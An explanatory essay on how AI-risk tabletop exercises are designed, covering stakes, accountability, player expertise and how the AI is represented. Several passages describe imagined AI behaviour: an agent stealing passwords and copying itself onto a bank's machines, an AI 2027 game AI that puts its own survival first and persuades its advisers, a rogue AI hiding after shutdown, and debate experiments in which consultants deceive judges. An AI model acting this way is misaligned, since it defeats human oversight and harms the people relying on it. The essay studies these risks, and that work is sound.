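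*Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects* (Fitzgerald, 2026) looks more narrowly at the same review. Of the review's 74 studies, 36 compare imaginary stakes with real ones, and in 26 of those the type of stakes affected the average of at least one outcome. Surveys that ask what people would pay for public goods, such as environmental protection, are especially unreliable. Fitzgerald cites one analysis that found people overstated the amount by 35% and another that found they overstated it by 200%. Several recent studies of other choices have found no significant difference, and some economists now question whether they need to pay participants at all.

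Fitzgerald replies that those studies test the wrong thing for anyone who wants to compare two conditions. In an invented example, 40% of company players with no legal duty to report call the agency at once, whether or not a call costs them real money. With the duty, 80% call when nothing is at stake, but only 50% when a call is expensive. A researcher who checked the effect of stakes only in the version without the duty would find none, and might conclude that unpaid players were good enough. In the unpaid exercise, the duty would then appear to raise reporting by 40 percentage points, when the effect with real stakes is 10. Fitzgerald reanalysed three experiments that varied both the stakes and another condition, and found that the usual check sometimes got even the direction of the bias wrong. So a designer cannot assume that exaggeration affects both versions equally and cancels out.

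Payments can also introduce motives that the real decision lacks. An official who would play for nothing might dislike playing for $10. Gneezy (2000) mentions that this may be because accepting very little can signal a general willingness to work for low pay. Gaechter, Kessler and Koenigstein (2008) note that explicit incentives may signal distrust and undermine voluntary cooperation. That would be a serious flaw in an exercise that tests whether rival companies warn each other of danger. In theory, a prize for the best player should encourage risk-taking and a concern for status, although Camerer and Hogarth say nobody had studied this very carefully.

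### When the role card sets the goal

Most exercises cannot pay people enough to matter, so designers make the stakes part of the story. The economist Vernon Smith, whom Camerer and Hogarth quote, thought that telling people to imagine making a profit could work in simple tasks but that imagined values were likely to be weak and erratic. Camerer and Hogarth respond that the evidence for this was good in certain market experiments but much thinner elsewhere.

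A more recent experiment supports Smith on effort. In *Real incentives really matter*, Drobner, Goerg and Kopsacheilis (2026) found that people worked slightly harder for imaginary pay than when nobody mentioned it, but much less hard than for real money. Vastly increasing the imaginary sums did not close the gap. If crisis exercises work the same way, a facilitator who raises the imagined death toll from a thousand to a billion will not get a matching increase in care. But deciding under pressure differs from performing a paid task, and a gripping scenario may hold people's attention better than an imaginary wage.

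Written goals are more useful for explaining to players what their character wants. Somebody who has spent years worrying about AI may play a much more cautious chief executive than most companies would appoint. A card that explains what the board expects can correct for this. But if the card defines winning as being the first company to build a superhuman AI, the players will race, and that result will only reflect the goal they were given. The same problem can arise in Intelligence Rising, which has its own victory conditions, and in games between language models, where changing the stated objective has changed the outcome.

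The designer can still learn from how the players race. The players may cut safety testing before anything else, or fail to notice that their goals would let both of them slow down. The designer can also change the card, giving half the groups the goal of launching first and the other half the goal of still being in business in ten years. If both halves race, the wording of the card is a less likely cause. If only the first half races, the exercise has shown how that goal affects players, but the designer needs other evidence that real companies have that goal.

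The gatekeeper in the AI-box game has a simple goal, which is to keep the AI in. Tuxedage advises gatekeepers to commit to this beforehand, whatever happens, and to keep repeating to themselves, "I must not lose the AI box experiment". This is sensible advice for winning, but a gatekeeper who follows it has stopped considering whether the AI is safe, which is the judgement a real gatekeeper would be there to make.

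### Having to justify a decision

Real decision-makers usually have to answer to someone, such as a board, a court or a parliamentary committee. Many exercises remove this pressure by promising not to reveal who said what. Players can then speak freely, but a player who, as chief executive, says nothing to the government for six hours will never have to explain that decision on television.

A designer can restore some of the pressure by telling players at the start that they will have to defend their decisions, but this does not reliably improve the decisions. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on when accountability reduces biases, has no effect on them or makes them worse. Hall (2015) cites their review as evidence that accountability can help or harm, and cites other work suggesting that people can have too much accountability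 as well as too little.

The effect of accountability depends largely on whether people must justify how they reached a decision (process accountability) or answer only for the result (outcome accountability). *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) compared the two in three studies where participants made judgements from several pieces of information. Process accountability led to better judgements in simple tasks, where each piece could be weighed separately, but not in more complex ones, where the meaning of one piece depended on the others. An AI incident resembles the complex tasks, since the meaning of copied passwords depends on whether an engineer was running a test. A designer therefore shouldn't expect that making players explain themselves will make them decide well.

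Making players justify their decisions puts them under the same demand that real officials face. Judging them on how they decided (process accountability) also suits exercises better than judging them on the outcome, which often depends on a facilitator or a die. In the password exercise, it would be unfair to blame the head of security for the agent's spread to the bank, but an assessor could reasonably ask why she gave up on calling the agency. The assessor should keep their own views to themselves beforehand, or the players may choose whatever they expect the assessor to like.

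The AI-box protocol does the opposite of what this standard requires, because its secrecy rule lets the gatekeeper report a release without explaining it. A real employee who released an AI would expect to have to explain every step. Someone who knows they will have to justify opening the box in writing may notice, while drafting the justification, that they don't have a good reason.

### Lives, careers and months of strain

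Designers cannot reproduce some real-world stakes in an exercise. They cannot put lives at risk for a study, and Camerer and Hogarth report that university ethics committees strongly object even to taking participants' money. Camerer and Hogarth therefore could not say how the prospect of losing money differs from the prospect of earning it. Players may be embarrassed in a debrief, but they don't risk their careers as an executive might by shutting down a profitable product.

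Exercises can still upset players. After losing as the AI, Yudkowsky was miserable for that day and the next, and Tuxedage refuses to play against friends for fear of losing their friendship. But a real crisis can last for months, during which the people in charge sleep badly and fall out with each other. Unlike a player with twenty minutes for a turn, they also have time to take advice and learn from early mistakes. Real decisions could therefore be either worse or better than those in the exercise.

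The absence of real stakes has the least effect on findings about missing knowledge. Camerer and Hogarth argue that payment does little when people lack the skill or knowledge a task requires. The chief executive in the password exercise did not know whom to call, and a $5,000 prize would not have changed that. The same goes for a duty officer who has no list of customers, or for two agencies that each believe the other is in charge. These people would also lack the answer at the start of a real crisis, though they would have more reason to look for it.

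Claims about what people are willing to sacrifice are much less secure. The chief executive agreed to a full shutdown as soon as the duty officer demanded it, but the player had nothing of their own to lose. If real stakes make people less generous, as they did in the experiments, a real chief executive would probably resist for longer. For the same reason, a refusal is often better evidence than a promise to cooperate. If players won't share a warning with a rival even when they have nothing of their own to lose, the designer has some reason to expect real companies to be at least as reluctant, provided that no role card told the players to win.

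## Players who have never held the role

Even a player with plenty at stake may decide badly, or just differently, because they have never done the job. Suppose a politics student plays the duty officer in the password exercise. She doesn't know whether her agency can legally order a shutdown, who has to sign the order, or how long a company usually takes to answer a call. A former duty officer would know all this, so the designer could solve the problem by recruiting one.

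The former duty officer lacks a different kind of experience. She may have handled dozens of break-ins, but a person or an ordinary program was behind each one. She has never faced an AI agent that steals passwords on its own initiative and copies itself onto another company's machines. Few people have, so the designer can't easily find someone more experienced. Her experience might even mislead her if she expects the intruder to want money or to stop for the night.

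The red-team player plays an AI, a role no person has ever held. An AI researcher can explain only how companies train these systems and how current ones behave. Recruiting experts instead of students therefore provides knowledge of the job, but not experience of a new kind of crisis or of being an AI.

How much the student's ignorance matters is partly an empirical question, and forecasting researchers have some evidence on it.

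### Students who acted out real conflicts

*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) tested whether people who act out a conflict reach the same decision as the real parties. It used six real conflicts, most of them disguised so that participants wouldn't recognise them. Participants chose from a list of possible decisions for each conflict, and a forecast was correct if it matched the real decision.

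One group of participants, mostly students, read the description and chose. Another consisted of 21 game theorists, specialists in the mathematics of strategic choice, with a median of six years' experience. The remaining 933 people, again mostly students, acted out the conflicts. Each read and adopted one role before reading about the conflict. In a nurses' pay dispute, for example, a group had two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator, all wearing name badges. The two sides arranged their own meetings but had to let the mediator in if they had not settled within 30 minutes. At the end, the players wrote down the group's decision or, if time had run out, the decision they thought it would have reached.

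The role-players' decisions matched the real ones 64% of the time, compared with 37% for the game theorists and 28% for people who just read the description. Picking at random would have been right 27% of the time.

Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, added three conflicts and dropped one in which only one side had taken part. These are the combined results, as percentages of correct forecasts:

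| Conflict | Random choice | Novices who read | Game theorists | Novices who played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists occupy a museum to demand state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players demand 55% of clubs' revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| An appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| A telephone company tries to take over a smaller one | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
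| Steel company managers consider buying new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| An employee disputes her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria come close to war over the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The role-players did best in all eight conflicts. If they and the game theorists had been equally good, each conflict would have been a coin toss, and the role-players would have had a 1 in 256 chance of winning all eight. In practice, a forecaster would hold several sessions and go by the most common decision. By that standard, the role-players were right about seven of the eight conflicts and the game theorists about three.

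Few people would have guessed this. Before giving talks on the subject, Green asked 77 people with an interest in conflicts, including academics, students and police educators, how accurate each method would be. Their median guesses were 50% for game theorists and 40% for novices in a role-play. People can also distrust a role-play they have taken part in. When New Zealand split up its state electricity generator in 1999, a competitor, Contact Energy, had its executives play the managers of the generating companies. The executives behaved so differently from how they expected such managers to behave that Contact ignored the result. One of its general managers later told Green that the role-play had been right.

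The students' success seems to have come from interacting with each other. *Role Playing* (Armstrong, 2001) describes a test in which 48 pairs of people read the role descriptions for two of the conflicts, discussed the situation from the parties' point of view and then predicted the outcome. Their predictions were almost identical to those of people who had never seen the roles. Students who act out a negotiation can discover that the other side won't give way, even if they don't know how union negotiators usually behave.

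Players also take on a role's interests surprisingly readily. Over 17 years and in 12 countries, Armstrong had groups act as the board of Upjohn, a drug company, in a conflict that Green later dropped: the US regulator wanted to remove Upjohn's drug Panalba from the market. None of the 83 groups withdrew the drug, and 76% decided to keep selling it and fight the ban, as the real board had. When Armstrong asked 71 people what they would do as individuals, only 2% chose that course. In a related experiment by Brief and colleagues, 39% of people voted to withdraw the drug when they cast a board member's vote alone, but no board that met did so. Armstrong had made up some details to emphasize how extreme the case was, so the close match with the real board is less impressive than it looks. The difference between individuals and boards is still large, and it suggests that a person who would personally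 call the agency about stolen passwords may not do so as one of several company executives.

### Criticisms and replies

Two commentaries in 2002, by Ido Erev and colleagues and by Paul Goodwin, suggested that some types of conflict might suit game theorists better than others. Green responded by looking for types that game theorists had tried to forecast, such as civil unrest, the entry of a new competitor and disputes over a shared resource. He added the takeover, the pay-grade dispute and the Euphrates crisis. The game theorists did better on these three conflicts than on the earlier ones, but they were right 39% of the time, compared with 63% for the role-players.

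It is also unclear how much game theory the game theorists used. Five economics students rated the game theorists' explanations for their first set of forecasts on knowledge of game theory, and most ratings were low. Forecasts with higher-rated explanations were right 48% of the time, compared with 33% for the rest, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Green accepts that he tested game theorists' knowledge and not formal models. This limits what he can conclude about game theory, but a designer of exercises mainly needs to know whether the novices came close to the real decisions.

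A more serious weakness for that purpose is that Green and his colleagues compiled six of the eight lists of options after the conflicts were over. Someone who knows the outcome may leave out options that seemed likely at the time, or describe the conflict in a way that hints at what happened. However, the game theorists and the novices who only read the material did little better than chance, so the material can't have made the answer obvious.

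The evidence also comes from a small group of researchers. Green took the role-play results for four of his first six conflicts from Armstrong's earlier studies. Armstrong then wrote one of the commentaries, *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment* (2002), in which he argued that the flaws in the design had favoured game theory, so role-play's real advantage was probably larger. Green replied to the commentators in *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002), saying that it would be valuable for advocates of game theory to repeat the research. Three years later, he still knew of no comparison of these methods except his own and Armstrong's.

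Role-play may also lose its advantage when many sides are involved. Starting in 1908, students at Washington and Lee University held mock conventions to choose a presidential candidate for the party out of office. Armstrong reports that they were right 13 times out of 18 up to 1984. On the 12 occasions when there was also an opinion poll, the students and the poll each picked the actual candidate eight times. An AI exercise with two governments, several companies and an AI system has more sides than a pay dispute but fewer than a convention.

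The biggest obstacle to applying Green's results to AI is that his players could easily understand what each side wanted. Almost anyone can imagine wanting higher pay or enough water. The people who wrote the descriptions could also read press reports about the real parties, and Green interviewed some of those parties. No such sources exist for the head of a company that has just built a superhuman AI, because nobody has held that role yet.

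### When experts and novices play the same role

Green mainly compared novices who played with experts who predicted, so his averages don't show that novices play as well as experts would. In one small test, he had ten people with relevant experience, including union negotiators, managers and professional mediators, play the nurses' dispute in two groups. The less experienced groups typically finished within an hour, but both expert groups were still negotiating after an hour and a half, when Green stopped them and asked what they would have decided. Both chose the real outcome, as had 16 of the 20 less experienced groups. Two groups are too few to establish whether novices and experts play differently, but the result suggests that novices may be a poor guide to how long a settlement takes.

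Casting players by ability made no visible difference either. In eight of the steel company groups, Green gave the chairman's role to a "natural leader" and a financial or planning role to someone good with numbers. Five of those eight groups reached the real decision, as did five of the nine groups with randomly assigned roles.

Green's doctoral thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, likewise found that expertise did not appear to affect the accuracy of forecasts. Forecasters were more accurate, at 45%, when they made structured comparisons with similar past conflicts. A former official's experience could help by supplying cases for comparison, but there are few similar cases for uncontrolled AI agents.

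Research outside forecasting has produced mixed findings. Armstrong cites a 1977 review by Mandel, who concluded that political role-plays gave similar results with experts and novices. Joshua Kertzer's *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), a meta-analysis, pools 162 paired comparisons from earlier experiments on both political elites and the public. He concludes that political scientists exaggerate how differently the two groups make decisions. Their attitudes to foreign policy do differ, but he attributes much of that gap to the groups' make-up, such as their education, rather than to what elites learn on the job. By contrast, *Can We Generalize from Student Experiments to the Real World in Political Science, Military Affairs, and International Relations?* (Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz, 2006) compared students with military officers on a counterterrorism problem and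 found significant differences.

Both findings can be right, because two groups may behave differently and still respond the same way to a change. Suppose 30% of student teams call the agency at once when they have no legal duty to report, and 50% do when they have one. For teams of former executives, the figures are 60% and 80%. The executives call more often, but the duty adds 20 percentage points in both groups. Kertzer compared effects like this. A designer who wants to know whether the duty makes a difference could therefore use students with some confidence, but they would be a poor guide to how often companies call.

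Experience should also matter more for some decisions than for others. A student deciding whether to retaliate against a hostile power must weigh much the same considerations as a minister would, but a student deciding which of a bank's systems to switch off can only guess.

### Presidents and Chinese officials in Intelligence Rising

Players of the AI strategy game Intelligence Rising run the governments of the United States and China and technology companies in both countries. Many early players had some idea of what a US president cares about and can do, but Avin and colleagues found that not many had a similar idea about technology chief executives or heads of AI labs.

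After 43 later games, Gruetzemacher and colleagues reported that players, who came mainly from the United States and Europe, were much more comfortable portraying Western actors than the Chinese government or Chinese companies. Twenty-one of the games took place in the UK and none in China, though eight were fully online. The facilitators doubted that the more confident portrayals were more accurate. A European who has watched American news and films for years may find it easy to play a US president but still portray one inaccurately.

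Even US citizens had trouble switching parties quickly when playing the US president. The game has a US election every two turns, which the facilitator decides with a die after considering events such as unrest or foreign interference, so the player may suddenly have to represent the other party. Portrayals of a newly elected Republican president also varied a great deal. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think this reflects how uncertain the real consequences of such an election would be. But the players may not have known how to play a Republican president, in which case the variation is weak evidence about real Republicans.

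The facilitators also observed that China usually acted more consistently than the United States and took AI safety at least as seriously. The people playing China were mostly Westerners from circles interested in AI risk, so this is better evidence of how such people imagine the Chinese government than of how it would behave.

Many of these players had expertise in AI, and at least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to. They could judge better than most people what a new AI system might make possible, but that is different from experience of governing a country. Over the years, players came to know more about AI risks and portrayed their roles more confidently, but the facilitators had no independent measure of whether the portrayals also became more accurate. Specialists in Chinese politics could provide one by rating written records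 of play without knowing who the players were.

### Comparing the remedies

Recruiting people who have done the job is the most direct remedy, and the only good one when the designer wants to find out what such people would need. But it is expensive. Green estimated that an experienced person needs about 40 hours to prepare the description of a conflict, and that a student's time costs at most a sixth of an expert's. On those figures, preparing and running ten one-hour sessions with six students each would cost at most the same as 50 hours of expert time, compared with 100 hours if experts played every role. The real difference is probably larger, because former ministers are much harder to book than students.

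Former officials may also know how their agency worked ten years ago, not how it works now. If a former minister says that no government would take a certain action, less experienced players may defer to them, even when the situation is just as new to the minister. Contact Energy's executives knew their industry well, which may be why they dismissed a result that turned out to be correct.

Briefing players takes less work. Before some early AI strategy games, a facilitator spent 15 to 30 minutes with each player, while for others the players did their own reading. Avin and colleagues later wrote sheets that describe each organisation and character. Armstrong recommends that players read their role before they read about the situation, because the role affects how they interpret the facts. In an experiment by Babcock and colleagues, 47 pairs of people learned their roles before reading about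 a law case and 47 pairs learned them afterwards, and the results of the role-plays differed between the two groups. Armstrong also recommends keeping the description of the situation to about a page, since players won't remember much more.

A student playing a duty officer could learn from a briefing of a page or two which laws apply and who signs the order, but she wouldn't acquire the habits of somebody who has done the job for years. A briefing also passes on its writer's opinions. If ten groups read the same sheet on how Chinese officials think and then all play China cautiously, they may agree only because of the sheet.

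Organizers can also ask players to do what they themselves would do in the role, instead of guessing what the real office-holder would do. Then nobody has to impersonate a Chinese minister, but the result shows only what these players would do with a minister's powers. Armstrong could not say which instruction gives better forecasts. He cites work by Kipper and Har-Even in which the choice made a substantial difference, and suggests using each instruction in some sessions and trusting the results less if they differ. Asking players to be themselves works best when the scenario includes their own job, such as when a bank's operations director plays a bank's operations director.

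A designer has to run the same exercise with experts and with novices to measure how much inexperience matters. If both groups respond the same way to the legal duty to report, the designer can use students for the many further runs needed to estimate the duty's effect. If former duty officers ask for a customer list and students never do, that role needs an expert, though students may still be good enough for the other roles.

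Agreement between the groups is less reassuring when the situation is new to everyone. Former duty officers and students may all assume that an agent will stop when the company shuts it down, because every program they have used has stopped when they closed it. The designer can't make this comparison for the player acting as the AI, because nobody has experience of that role.

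## How an AI that does not exist is represented

No player has experience of being an advanced AI, so the designer needs another source for the AI's behaviour. A person can play the AI, a written scenario can describe what it has done, a technology chart can set what it can do, or the facilitator can rule on each request that players make of it. The choice of method determines whose beliefs about AI become part of the result.

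In the password exercise, a person on the red team played the AI. This player decided that the agent would copy itself onto the bank's machines, and the facilitator decided whether it could. With a written scenario, the facilitator would announce at the start of the second turn that the agent had reached the bank, regardless of what the company had done. A technology chart might allow agents to copy themselves but not to hide from monitoring software, and the red-team player would have to plan within those limits. To use the last method, the designer could give the bank a defensive AI. If the bank's director asked it to find every copy within an hour, the facilitator would rule on whether it succeeded.

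| How the AI enters | Whose beliefs about AI enter the result | What players can still change |
|---|---|---|
| A person plays it | The player's, about what it would want and try, and the facilitator's, about what would work | Nearly everything, since the AI player can respond to them |
| A written scenario describes it | The writers' | How people respond, but usually not what the AI has done |
| A technology chart limits it | The chart's designers', about which abilities are possible and in what order | Which abilities they pursue and how they use them |
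| The facilitator rules on requests | The facilitator's, one ruling at a time | What they ask the AI to do |

A written scenario makes runs easy to compare because every group faces the same AI. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports on a series of exercises of this kind. A chart, such as the one in Intelligence Rising, also stays the same between runs but leaves players more freedom. A person playing the AI can surprise everyone, including the designer, but someone else in the role might have produced a very different AI. A facilitator can deal with requests that no writer foresaw, but may be stricter at some times than at others. Most designs combine several of these methods, so an observer may have to work out who decided each of the AI's actions.

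### Two imagined working days at METR

METR, a research organisation that studies what AI systems can do and what risks they pose, published *We spent 2 hours working in the future* on 19 March 2026. In it, Thomas Kwa describes a tabletop exercise that he designed and facilitated. One manager and two researchers played themselves and worked on their current priorities, so nobody had to take on an unfamiliar role. They wanted to learn how they would work with much better AI, what would delay them and how much faster they would be.

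The imagined systems had a *time horizon* of about 200 hours. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The best real systems of February 2026 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, and METR expected systems to reach 200 hours in 12 to 18 months. In the scenario, only METR had the imagined systems. Everyone else still used the technology of February 2026, which METR still had to evaluate.

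When a task's result was easy to verify, the imagined AI had a 50% chance of completing it if it would take a human 200 hours, and an 80% chance if it would take 40. It ran twice as fast as the fast mode of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model of the time, and METR could afford to use it at that speed. It could write as well as a junior METR employee if it had the relevant background. It had the same strengths and weaknesses as the AI of early 2026, so it was far better at verifiable tasks than at messy ones.

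The scenario gave no success rate for tasks that were harder to verify, so Kwa decided how well the AI did on those. He watched the spreadsheet where players entered their own and their agents' actions for each simulated hour, and he asked for explanations. He then estimated how long a person would need for the work, based on what he knew about how long similar work had taken METR staff. In an earlier version, he scored each task's messiness from 0 to 5 and rolled for success. That was too cumbersome with three players who each took 16 or more actions, and the scores were also subjective.

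Each turn represented half a working day and took 15 minutes, with five minutes for a team meeting and ten for simulating about five hours of work. The players completed four turns, or two working days, and spent the rest of the two hours choosing goals and discussing what had happened.

Most players estimated that they had worked three to five times as fast as in February 2026, or done one to two weeks' work in two days. Because the agents carried out instructions almost at once, the remaining delays came from collecting data from people, running long experiments, and waiting for comments from colleagues, managers and outside advisers. The players' attention was also in short supply. On the second simulated day, Nate Rush was kept busy just understanding what the other two players' agents had built. When agents can carry out three ideas as easily as one, it makes sense to try all three,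 but somebody has to keep track of them. Players also had to plan ahead so that long, well-defined tasks were ready for the agents to do overnight.

Kwa illustrates these bottlenecks with an imaginary research project on whether several AI agents could sabotage research together. The project takes about 42 days, but the agents work for only about eight hours, not counting time spent running the tests. METR waits ten days for access to an unreleased model and later gives the model's developer 14 days to review the findings.

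### What the speed-up can mean

The imagined systems had about 17 times the time horizon of the real ones (200 ÷ 12). Kwa notes that if this produced a threefold speed-up, speed would grow roughly as the time horizon raised to the power 0.39. The exponent *a* solves 17ᵃ = 3, so *a* = ln 3 / ln 17 = 0.39. The upper estimate, a fivefold speed-up, gives an exponent of ln 5 / ln 17 = 0.57.

These exponents lead to very different forecasts as the time horizon grows:

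| Time horizon compared with February 2026 | In hours | Speed-up with exponent 0.39 | Speed-up with exponent 0.57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 times | 200 | 3 | 5 |
| 100 times | 1,200 | 6 | 14 |
| 289 times (17 × 17) | 3,500 | 9 | 25 |
| 1,000 times | 12,000 | 15 | 51 |

To work ten times as fast as in February 2026, METR would need AI with a time horizon of about 4,500 hours, or more than two years of one person's working time, if the lower exponent is used. With the higher exponent, the time horizon would need to be about 690 hours, or four months of working time.

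Both columns also assume that speed follows a power law, which the exercise did not test. It produced one estimate for one time horizon, and many other curves would fit it. The bottlenecks suggest a curve that flattens out. If a three-day job takes one day with the imagined AI, and the researcher spends that whole day waiting for a colleague's comments, better AI for the researcher will not shorten the job further.

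The speed-up of three to five times is an estimate, not a measurement, because nobody did the work. The players wrote down what they would ask for, Kwa judged whether the AI would manage it, and everyone then estimated how long the same work would have taken in February 2026. If Kwa had been stricter about messy tasks, the speed-up would have been smaller, and the exercise could not have shown which standard was right. A researcher who read his account said that real agents often made poor decisions that were invisible in the final output, and that finding them used up much of the time saved. Kwa warns that optimism may have skewed the number and that it would vary between teams.

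The estimate is therefore best read as the useful opinion of a few well-informed people in early 2026. Kwa would also like to run a version about AI research itself and use its speed-up estimate in forecasts of AI progress. A forecaster who did so would need to treat that number as another expert's guess, not as data for checking their own forecast.

The observations about workflow depend less on Kwa's rulings. If an agent does two weeks of programming in three hours and a reviewer still takes five days, the reviewer is the bottleneck whether the agent succeeds 50% or 70% of the time. Kwa says this is already happening with tasks that agents do well.

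Some of these observations are more reliable than others. The outside reviewers were slow partly because the scenario denied them better AI. Players also felt that they had no time to develop ideas before the agents carried them out, but they had only ten minutes to play through five simulated hours, which may explain some of that pressure. Tom Cunningham, another player, thought that agents could reduce the feedback bottleneck by predicting what a manager would say about a draft, so that the author could fix the predictable problems before asking for a real review. METR could test these ideas with little effort by recording how long real drafts wait for comments as its agents improve.

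### A player who acts for the AI

METR's imagined AI had no aims of its own and either completed a task or failed. That was enough for a study of productivity, but many AI safety researchers worry about an AI that works against the people using it. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, allows for this in its tabletop exercises by having a player act as the AI systems.

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* (June 2025), Steven Adler describes playing the AI. About a dozen players sat around a table, including a US president, his chief of staff and one person who represented the whole AI safety community. Each 30-minute round covered a few months. The AI became more capable at the pace of the *AI 2027* forecast, in which superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027.

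Adler first rolled dice to determine the AI's values. The result was an AI that was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity if the two conflicted.

Three sets of beliefs shaped this AI. The forecasters decided how capable it would be and when, the designers decided what values the dice could produce and how likely each was, and Adler decided what an AI with those values would do. Using dice helps because the other players cannot assume that the AI is hostile. A run in which the dice produce a hostile AI can show how the people playing governments and companies respond and whether they notice the problem in time, but it is not evidence of how often a real company would build such an AI.

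Different versions of the exercise also change the human roles. In one, an unusually cautious and competent US government leads an international agreement to pause AI development. A participant in one run of that version reported that the humans won easily. The same person later played a version in which China was the cautious and competent government, and the AI systems won easily. In that version, China had less computing power and leverage, and the story began only about nine months before the arrival of superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human.

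Caution in Washington may matter more than caution in Beijing, but two single runs are too few to show it. A bolder player in China's seat might have found a way to force a deal. The AI systems in the exercises also gained influence by persuading the people they advised, and the participant doubted that real AI would be that persuasive. If the facilitator had allowed less persuasion, the second run might have ended differently.

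Repeating an exercise with different people playing the AI would show how much the outcome depends on the player. Outside groups can do some of these runs. Sentient Futures' *AGIxAnimals wargame* reports that its organisers ran the *AI 2027* exercise once unchanged to learn how it worked, then rewrote the scenario to focus on animal welfare.

### Playing a mind more capable than one's own

Adler points out that he is not a superintelligence, and that his plans were probably all worse than a real one's. A person can play an AI that has more money, more copies of itself or different values, but can't carry out a plan they can't think of.

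Players sometimes fill this gap by assuming that the AI would think of something. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a crisis game in which the players responded to a rogue AI by unplugging all the servers internationally, which took a few months. By then, a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers elsewhere. The players largely agreed that they had lost, because the AI would probably find a way to expand its power, perhaps through hacking, manipulation, or some method they would never think of. They may have been right, but nobody had to produce a method that worked. The ending shows what the players, who were AI thinkers and current or former officials, believed about superintelligence. An opinion survey could have found this out with less effort.

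One reply is that a human player can still provide a lower bound on what the AI could do. If an ordinary person finds a way past the defences, an AI at least as capable could find it too, and might find better ones. The argument from the AI-box game has the same form.

The bound holds only if the plan would really work. The agent's spread to the bank in the password exercise depended on a die roll, so the result is a lower bound only on what the red-team player and the facilitator could imagine. A security engineer could provide better evidence by trying the same attack on an isolated copy of the bank's network. The human player also must not have had advantages that the AI would lack, such as being able to watch the president's face or having once worked with the chief of staff. The defenders must be about as good as real ones, who might have AI systems of their own.

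An AI may also not be "at least as capable" as Adler at everything, because AI abilities are uneven. In its scenario, METR assumed an AI that was excellent at verifiable tasks and only decent at messy ones. Such an AI might be much better than Adler at breaking into a computer but worse at guessing which of two ministers will change sides. If Adler's plan depends on the second skill, it doesn't set a lower bound on what that AI could do.

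If the AI player wins by a sound method, a more capable AI could probably win as well. A win for the humans is much weaker evidence that their defences are adequate, because a more capable AI might still have beaten them.

Designers can reduce the problem by giving the AI player advantages that don't require greater intelligence. In the password exercise, a team of five could play the agent, take an hour over each turn while the company gets twenty minutes, and read the notes the other players pass to each other. This would represent an AI that is faster and better informed than its opponents, but it still couldn't reason better than five people can in an hour.

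### Human debaters in place of AI systems

Research on debate can be used to compare human stand-ins with actual AI systems, because researchers began with people and later replaced them with AI. In debate, a method of supervising AI, two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do decides which is right. Researchers hope that false claims are harder to defend than to expose, so that the judge can reach correct answers they could not have found alone.

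AI systems could not yet debate in ordinary language when *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) was published, so it proposed using people as the two debaters and the judge. The experiments would test whether honesty is the winning strategy for a given task and judge. Honest debaters winning most of the time would not be enough to show this, because more practised liars might learn to beat them.

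Informal trials of debate show how easily a human stand-in for an AI can mislead. In one game, two debaters saw a picture of a cat or a dog and argued about which it was. The judge saw only the rectangles they drew and one pixel that each revealed at the end. The honest debater usually won, but the judge could also have exposed the liar by giving each debater 15 seconds to list details. People struggle to invent details that quickly, but an AI might not. In another trial, experts debated a question in theoretical computer science, and the lay judge believed the liar because of a misunderstanding that the honest debater failed to notice. In a later debate, the judge could comment and ask questions throughout, and every judge who read it picked the honest debater.

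Irving and Askell worried most about experiments that would make debate look safe when it was not. Experts usually have practice at telling the truth in their field but not at lying about it, so human liars may lose debates for reasons that would not apply to an AI. Irving and Askell also expected that more advanced AI systems would be harder to make reliably do what people want, so they thought a failure of the method in these early tests might be easier to believe than a success. This is the lower-bound argument again, since if a human can fool a judge, a better liar presumably could too.

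*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported the first large test with skilled human debaters. Of the 19 participants, 12 were undergraduates on New York University's debate team. The questions were about science fiction stories that only the debaters could read, so they knew more than the judge without having to be more intelligent. Debaters could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Debaters who were lying often took longer to write, so the judge saw neither side's message until both were ready.

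For comparison, some judges questioned a single expert, called a consultant, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. The researchers also repeated both arrangements, keeping human judges but replacing the human experts with GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI.

| Who played the experts | Judges correct after a debate | Judges correct after questioning one consultant | Judges deceived when the consultant argued for the wrong answer |
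|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 74% | 40% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% | 13% |

The students were three times as good as GPT-4 at deceiving a judge when nobody was there to contradict them. An experiment that used only 2023 AI systems would have shown no benefit from debate and might have suggested that lying consultants were a minor problem. In this respect, the students represented a more persuasive future AI better than those systems did.

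Michael and colleagues conclude that as experts become more skilled, debate works better and consultancy works worse. That is plausible, but people and GPT-4 differ in more than skill. Training GPT-4 to be helpful and honest may have made it an unusually poor liar. The researchers also added the consultancies and the AI experts partway through the study, so the participants were not exactly the same in each condition.

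The 40% is useful as a rough lower bound on how often a skilled AI consultant could deceive similar judges on similar questions. The 84% could be lower with more capable AI, because better debaters might also be better at lying. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters may have missed winning dishonest strategies or given up on them too early.

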